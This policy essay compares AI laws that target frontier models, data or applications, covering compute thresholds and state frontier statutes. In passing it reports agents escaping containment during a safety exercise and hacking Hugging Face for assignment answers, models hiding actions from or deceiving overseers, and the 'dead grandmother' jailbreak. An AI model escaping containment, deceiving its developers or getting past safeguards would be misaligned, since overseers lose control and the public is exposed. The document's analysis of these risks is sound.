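# Choosing what AI regulation should target: models, training data or applications

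## What an AI law can regulate

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Each law needs a regulatory target, which is what its rules apply to. The target can be the data that goes into an AI system, the trained system, the company that trained it, or the tasks people use it for. A 2025 California statute applies to companies that train very large models, however those models are later used. A 2026 Colorado statute applies when software built on a model of any size helps to decide who gets a job or a loan.

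Choosing whether to regulate models, training data or applications is hard because one organisation often causes a problem that another notices, and the one that notices may be unable to fix it.

### From training data to the person affected

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, runs data through it and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. A general-purpose model, which some laws call a foundation model, can handle many different tasks and go into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, though each law draws that line differently.

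AI development starts with data. Some of it comes from platforms that collect it from their own users and some from firms that assemble and label it, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes. A law can forbid developers to use certain material, make them pay for it, or make them disclose it. California already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data online, according to a bill digest that CalMatters publishes.

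A law can require notice of a large training run, or precautions during it. Training needs specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify how much compute a developer used, which would give regulators a source of information other than the developer.

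Once training ends, a law can require tests of the model or put conditions on its release. After release, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still alter the model, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the published weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Rules can also apply to the developer as a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a firm that protects a powerful algorithmic secret poorly, and a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to train its own models. No test of the firm's models would reveal its weak security.

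A model becomes an application when someone puts it to a specific use. This often involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of specialised data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In arrangements like these, the model's developer also supplies the computing power for fine-tuning, so the developer and its customer both shape the product. The organisation that uses the finished system is the deployer, and it may have bought the system from a vendor rather than from the developer. At this stage, a law can ban a use or require an audit or a human reviewer. It can also give rights to people affected by a decision, such as notice that software played a part in it and an explanation of the outcome.

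Real supply chains are more complicated than this. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 model developers, ran an automated search through more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations with some link to the business. They call the result a network because firms hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. Their coverage is densest around the large developers and misses private deals, so the true number of downstream firms is surely higher.

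The most important consideration for a lawmaker is how knowledge and control are divided among the firms that develop, adapt and use a model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but do not know how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable. The bank or employer that uses the result understands its own use best, but may never hear of a flaw that someone earlier in the chain found. A law that puts the whole burden on any one of them will hold it liable for things it could neither see nor change. The EU's AI Act therefore sets separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers.

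### Trigger, duty and harm

Someone who says that a law "regulates models" may be talking about its trigger, its duties or its purpose. The trigger is the test that decides whether the law applies. The duty is what the law requires, and the duty-bearer is whoever must do it. The purpose is to prevent a particular harm. Debate about AI law often treats the trigger, duties and purpose as the same, but they can concern different things.

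California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers because of the models they train, but it also regulates how those companies operate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI. According to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that covers their internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using their own models in-house. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that in-house use.

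Ball and Ramakrishnan call this pairing of a model-based trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. They would prefer to base the trigger on the company too, for instance on its annual spending on AI research. Colorado's statute, Senate Bill 26-189, targets applications instead. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will apply from January 2027, unless a court delays it, to software that materially influences decisions in listed areas of life.

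| Law or proposal | Trigger | Duty-bearer | Harm in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | A single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative text | More than $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research | Developer | New kinds of risk from the most advanced systems |
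| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences a decision about employment, education, lending and similar matters | Vendor, for documentation; deployer, for notices and human review | Adverse decisions that people cannot understand or contest |
| US employment discrimination law | Discrimination in hiring, with or without AI | Employer; courts are still working out how far vendors are liable | Unequal treatment of applicants |

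Timing limits which triggers a law can combine with which requirements. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A law triggered by the number of users can't easily require care over training data, because the developer will have finished training before learning that the law applies.

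### An applicant-screening tool

An employer might buy software that a vendor built on a general-purpose model to recommend which job applicants to interview. The software might pass over qualified applicants from one group slightly more often than equally qualified applicants from another.

Bias in a hiring application may come from the underlying model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except for a name that employers tend to read as Black or as White, and the model had to answer yes or no to an interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White-coded names for interviews 2.12 percentage points more often. The thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points.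 An employer could therefore reverse the bias of its hiring process just by accepting a software update.

The audit used one fixed set of instructions, so it does not show how much a vendor's or an employer's own settings would change its results. The parties dispute the effect of such settings in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit in which job applicants allege that a vendor's screening software discriminated against them. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. In November the company asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built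 the disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Its tools may differ considerably from the imaginary one here, but both raise the question of who is responsible for the result.

A rule aimed at the application is most likely to catch this problem, but how early it does so depends on the duty it imposes. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and an audit can find a two-point gap by comparing thousands of decisions. Colorado dropped the impact assessments its earlier law would have required. Under its new statute, employers must give notice that they use such software, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. These duties will help an applicant whose file contains an error, but they will do less about a small statistical gap, which no single rejected applicant can see.

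When a screening tool discriminates, the employer can stop using it immediately, and the vendor can test other models and switch. Only the developer can retrain the model and so correct every product that relies on it, yet Colorado's law excludes companies whose components end up in a screening tool without their actual knowledge. California's SB 53 would not help either, because it does not cover discrimination, and the widest racial gap in the audit came from a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, far too small to meet the law's threshold.

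### The same model in a cyberattack

A criminal could use the same general-purpose model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. The deployer is then the criminal, who will not follow rules on responsible use. Criminal law already forbids the attack, but courts can punish the criminal only afterwards, and only if the police find them.

The developer has the best chance of preventing the misuse. It can test the model's hacking ability before release, train it to refuse such requests, and suspend accounts that look suspicious. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a model's score at finding software vulnerabilities could even trigger a law's requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that preventing prohibited outputs works more reliably in the model itself than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. Prevention is much harder with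 an open-weight model. An attacker can run it privately and try to fine-tune the refusals away, so the developer's last good chance to act is before it publishes the weights. After that, it is mainly up to the hospital and its software suppliers to fix the vulnerability.

A model-based trigger and a duty on the developer therefore seem to fit this case, and SB 53 has both. But it counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight and the harm exceeds the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step appears to fall outside this definition, however bad the result. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of an AI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself, so autonomous attacks are no longer just hypothetical. Safeguards against them would probably hinder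 human-directed attacks too, but the statute does not require developers to plan for human-directed attacks.

### Why general-purpose models made the choice contentious

When a bank commissions a model that only scores loan applications, it makes little difference whether the law regulates the model or the lending, because the model has only one use. The choice matters more for general-purpose models, since the same weights can serve an employer, a hacker and many other people whose uses nobody has listed. Ball's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) describes a difficult case. The EU's AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school, and OpenAI had just released a general chatbot that would guess a person's mood from a phone camera if asked. Ball wondered whether the ban made the chatbot unlawful in European classrooms.

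Regulating applications also involves far more organisations than regulating frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, while Workday alone has more than 11,500 organisations as customers. A regulator of frontier developers can know each firm well but will learn about most uses second-hand. Regulating applications lets it see the uses, but it then has to deal with thousands of organisations that did not train the model and cannot inspect it.

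Three groups dominate the dispute over targets. Existential-risk advocates prioritise preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and tend to favour rules for frontier models and their developers. Near-term-harm advocates prioritise harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and tend to favour rules for applications and training data. Many companies and free-market writers oppose most new AI law and say that, if government must act, it should regulate uses. Some would go further and rely on existing law, such as laws against fraud and theft, updated where necessary. In a 2024 post, Ball called this conduct-level regulation and preferred it to the EU's lists of uses. People do not always keep to one group's position. In the same post, Ball accepted federal reporting requirements for models above 10^26 operations, and a year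 later he and Ramakrishnan proposed a statute aimed at the largest developers.

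## The case for regulating frontier models

Existential-risk advocates want the law to target frontier models because they think a model can be dangerous before anyone has put it to use. Their argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities and tendencies arise in training and travel with the model into every application.
2. The people who use the model cannot detect or remove them.
3. Some of the harms can occur before release, and some are permanent.
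4. So few developers train these models that a regulator can supervise them all.

If the premises hold, a law that applies only once somebody uses a model will often come too late and will fall on people who can't fix the problem. This is true even if extinction is unlikely, since a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be reason enough to regulate the model itself.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, accept that rules on use can deal with many of AI's dangers and that many harmful uses are already crimes. They compare AI with aviation, where the US regulator approves new aircraft and separate rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. They want similar rules for the development and release of AI models, in addition to rules on use.

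### Is the danger in the model?

A model that can find unknown flaws in software has that capability whether a bank or a criminal is running it. A model can also have tendencies, which are things it is inclined to do without instructions, such as hiding its actions from the people in charge of it. Anderljung and Korinek describe reliable control of a model's behaviour as a largely unsolved technical problem, so a developer could produce a harmful tendency by accident and pass it on to every customer.

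Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that the danger lies in the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output does harm depends on context, which the model usually lacks. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The text of a phishing email can be identical to that of ordinary marketing, and the harm comes from the link or attachment the sender adds. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write persuasive emails in general. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers.

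Anderljung and Korinek partly concede this, writing that telling harmful from beneficial use may depend heavily on context that the developer never sees. But the phishing example favours the critics, because nearly everyone can already write an email. Context matters less when an ability is rare and most people who would gain it should not have it, as with expert help in making a nerve agent. It matters least for a model's tendencies, because an operator's good intentions don't protect against an AI agent that conceals what it is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that no model is safe or unsafe in itself, but whether a model can write working exploits is still a fact about the model, and a law can apply to it.

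Another weakness of the premise is that some capabilities appear only after training. Researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step. Anderljung and Korinek rightly cite this as evidence that capabilities are hard to predict. It also means that a test before release can miss an ability that depends on a prompting technique nobody has thought of yet, so they want developers to repeat their risk assessments after release. Their evidence does not support a law that relies on a single approval.

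### Who can find and fix it

As with the biased hiring tool, a deployer can stop using a faulty model but cannot fix it for anyone else. Deployers are also unlikely to notice dangerous capabilities. A hospital that subscribes to a model, for example, has no reason to check whether the model can design a pathogen.

Developers can't reliably remove dangerous capabilities either. In April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to recite the instructions as a bedtime story. Anderljung and Korinek report this case and a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that sophisticated attackers can often bypass current safeguards, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington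 think tank CSIS.

Developers can reduce risk without relying on the model to refuse. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict access to vetted customers, delay the release, or keep the weights private. Users can't do any of this. But these measures work only until somebody else offers an equally capable model without them. Anderljung and Korinek noted that an open model comparable to GPT-3 took roughly two years to appear. The lag is now much shorter. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put it at about half a year for cybersecurity. Controlling developers therefore mostly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it.

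### Harm before release, and harm that lasts

Rules on applications take effect only once a model has been put to use in one, but a model can do damage earlier, while its developer is testing it or using it in-house. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A law about how customers use AI would not have applied, because no customer was involved.

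Other harms are hard to reverse. Once model weights are stolen or published, they cannot be recalled. Advocates also fear that the first serious failure could be too large to recover from. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, responded in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and that the veto was a gamble with public safety.

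Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest argument against regulating on this basis. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, the decisive safeguards come when hospitals, banks and regulators decide what to let AI do. They argue that a sudden loss of control would require people to give a great deal of power to systems that had not proved reliable.

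The essay then compares two strategies. Nonproliferation means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, for instance by fixing software flaws faster or building early-warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They argue that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, that it concentrates power in a few companies, and that a society relying on it would be badly exposed once a single dangerous model leaked. Resilience would be useful even if the forecasts of catastrophe were wrong.

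The point about brittleness is good, but the one about slow adoption is less convincing as an answer to the people it addresses. Hospitals may take decades to adopt a technology, but criminals don't have to go through a procurement process, and a developer can use its own model the day training ends. Relying on resilience also means assuming that society will still be able to learn from the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly reply that nobody has a sound method for estimating how likely an unrecoverable failure is. That likelihood seems to be the main point of disagreement, and no experiment so far has settled it.

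In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that aligning AI with human intentions is an unsolved problem, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worth having. So Narayanan and Kapoor object to controlling who may develop AI, but not to every duty a law could place on developers.

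### Are there few enough developers to supervise?

Anderljung and Korinek expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power alone, so rules for these models would apply to only a handful of rich companies. That is a practical advantage, since thousands of organisations deploy AI. They acknowledge that heavier burdens on the leading companies could concentrate the market further, and to counter this they propose public computing resources for smaller developers and stronger antitrust enforcement.

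The obvious objection is that dangerous models may not stay expensive. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that if smaller models, perhaps open-source ones, came to dominate, regulators might need to shift their attention to how people use AI. According to the text of California's 2025 law SB 53 in AGORA, the state's legislature likewise found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

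If the aim of supervision is to keep a capability from spreading, the case for regulating frontier models weakens every time training gets cheaper. But if the aim is to learn about a new danger before it spreads, a few leading developers are still the right place to look, because new capabilities will usually appear there first. Early proposals pursued both aims, while the laws that have passed mainly pursue the second.

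### From licensing to SB 1047

The term "frontier AI" comes from a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Korinek and many co-authors from universities, think tanks and industry. The paper suggested that governments might require developers to get a license to release a frontier model, and perhaps even to train one. OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year, according to CSIS.

For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek proposed a "safety case". The company would have to show a regulator that its model posed no unacceptable risk, and the regulator would probe the evidence and decide. They reject the alternative of allowing every model that the regulator has not proved unsafe, because the stakes are high and the companies know far more than the regulator does. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors already carry this burden of proof.

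California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, did not require licensing but was still demanding. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the requirement that, before training a model, a developer put in place, among other things, the capability to promptly carry out a full shutdown. Developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were.

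Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he also wrote that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

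Supporters of SB 1047 thought he had exaggerated its burden. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in the newsletter thezvi that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but not the shutdown requirement or the duties on computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

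A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and his objections to SB 1047 only partly explain why. SB 53 also has a size-based trigger, its revenue test makes it even easier for a small developer to avoid the main duties, and it takes no more account of context than SB 1047 did. It does address his demand for evidence, since it follows the emphasis on transparency in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which he commissioned after the veto. The larger change was that the duties became much lighter. CSIS attributes the disappearance of the toughest provisions from later state bills largely to industry opposition.

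### What the three state laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

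| Law | Status | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Shutdown capability | Whistleblower protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Required | 72 hours | Required | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional | 15 days | Not required | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours | Not required | No |
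| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Every year | 72 hours | Not required | Yes |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI: six state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found the same four measures in all nine. The developer must write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, though it may redact sensitive parts.

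Suppose a developer decides that a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen would be too dangerous to release openly. Its framework would set that threshold and describe the precautions to take if a model crossed it, such as limiting access and guarding the weights more closely. The risk assessment would test whether a new model had crossed the threshold, and if it had, the developer would take those precautions. Publication would let outsiders judge whether the plan is good and, to some extent, whether the developer followed it.

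The state laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework and prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about it, but they leave the content largely to the company. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" setting risk thresholds and applying precautions, but does not specify any threshold. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would apparently comply. New York's wording is slightly firmer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a detailed description of how the developer "handles" each matter. The state's financial regulator can also write further rules.

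Illinois addresses a different weakness, that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping its promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have no financial interest in the developer and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the audit covers compliance, so an auditor could approve a company that had faithfully carried out an inadequate plan.

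New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. CSIS reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, which would have been closer to licensing, but the legislature removed that provision. None of the three states gives an official the power to block a release because the model is dangerous.

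All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it on that ground, even though the thief might use the weights years later. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

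Penalties are small for companies of this size. California's run up to $1 million, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's is the same. The full set of duties applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws probably depend more on publicity and the fear of being caught in a false statement than on fines.

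No one knows whether any of these measures reduces risk. CSIS cites discouraging evidence about voluntary practice. A 2025 index found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and another rating gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. These results support making the measures compulsory, but they can't show that compulsion works. California will not publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to this shortage of evidence. Acting too soon could lock in ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed, so the law makes companies disclose what they know and leaves stronger measures for later.

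### A ban on superintelligence

Some advocates think disclosure is far from enough. They argue that if developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, and the first failure could be permanent, there may be no tests good enough for the most powerful systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, extends this reasoning to a ban.

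*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying either kind, regardless of any safety case. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

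Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls it a profound mistake that would give up medical advances, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. This partly answers the objection that the ban is unilateral, but the agreements would come after the American ban and might never be reached.

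The definition is a more serious problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. Current models match or outperform people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, so the objection is plausible even under the summary's main definition. It also weakens the best reply to ITIF, that the permanent ban covers only hypothetical future machines and leaves useful AI alone. Reason reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress.

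### Claude Mythos and the June export order

In 2026 a developer and then the US government each restricted a frontier model before it had caused a known disaster. Neither acted under a law written for that purpose.

In April, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of vetted organisations so that they could secure their software. Two years earlier, Anderljung and Korinek had already recommended that systems able to find new software flaws be used to help patch them before hackers got access to such systems.

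The episode supports several of the premises. The ability was in the model, and the developer discovered it and could hold it back. A rule about uses could hardly have done the same, since defenders and attackers would both have been looking for software flaws. The episode also shows that control and resilience can work together, because the restriction gave defenders more time. But no one can know what attackers would have done with an open release, and the size of the danger was unclear. Epoch AI (June 2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was uncertain. Anthropic had to decide before that review existed, as a regulator would have.

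CSIS also argues that the outcome depended entirely on the company's willingness to hold back, because no authority could have compelled it to, and a competitor with the same model might have decided otherwise. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, briefly considered requiring government review before release, but its June executive order set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access.

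On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12, the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which did not return until July 1.

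The government was able to act within days because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Such an order would have achieved very little if the weights had been published. But the legal tool was a poor fit. The directive applied according to citizenship, so on its face it treated a Canadian hospital's security team the same as a foreign spy and did not cover an American criminal. Anderljung and Korinek had anticipated this problem in January 2024, when they listed several existing powers that a government might use to stop a dangerous model and observed that none was designed for that purpose.

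The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that developers now face a licensing system in practice. Under the system that Anderljung and his co-authors had in mind, a developer would know what it had to prove. In November 2026, however, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence of safety would be enough.

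## How laws decide which models count as frontier

The main laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability when identifying frontier models. Legislators care most about what a model can do, but developers can't test that until they have trained it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 too, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

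### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

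Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is above the EU's threshold but below California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

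Some accounts of these laws wrongly give the thresholds in operations per second, when they count the total operations used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks. A machine that did 10^26 operations per second would need about 320 billion of them. The mistake may come from Biden's order, which set a separate threshold for computing clusters in operations per second.

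### The case for compute

The argument for using compute starts from scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes. When developers add data and compute in the right proportions, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, so they can roughly forecast the result of a training run before paying for it. Lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, though this link is looser than the one between compute and error.

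Heim and Koessler list several other practical advantages of using training compute. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can check how much a developer used without seeing the developer's code or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. Other measures lack at least one of these features.

Some supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would help decide which precautions it needed. Catching some harmless models is acceptable, since their developers would face only some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse,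 because the tests that might have revealed the danger never become compulsory. The most serious objections to compute thresholds are therefore about capable models that stay below them.

### What a compute threshold misses

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote Hooker's complaint that many improvements to models are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". They want to keep the thresholds, but their estimates suggest that these omissions are a large problem.

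Better training methods are the most general reason that capable models can fall below a compute threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate held, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, and less than 5 × 10^23 after three years. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the trend but don't consider it circumvention, because it is gradual and regulators can adjust for it.

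Whether legislators should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the law's purpose. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous capability now takes less compute. But cheaper computing also brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The threshold has to fall every year if legislators want to control a particular capability, but it can rise if they want to watch the companies at the frontier.

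A developer can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 operations from scratch might then need only 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

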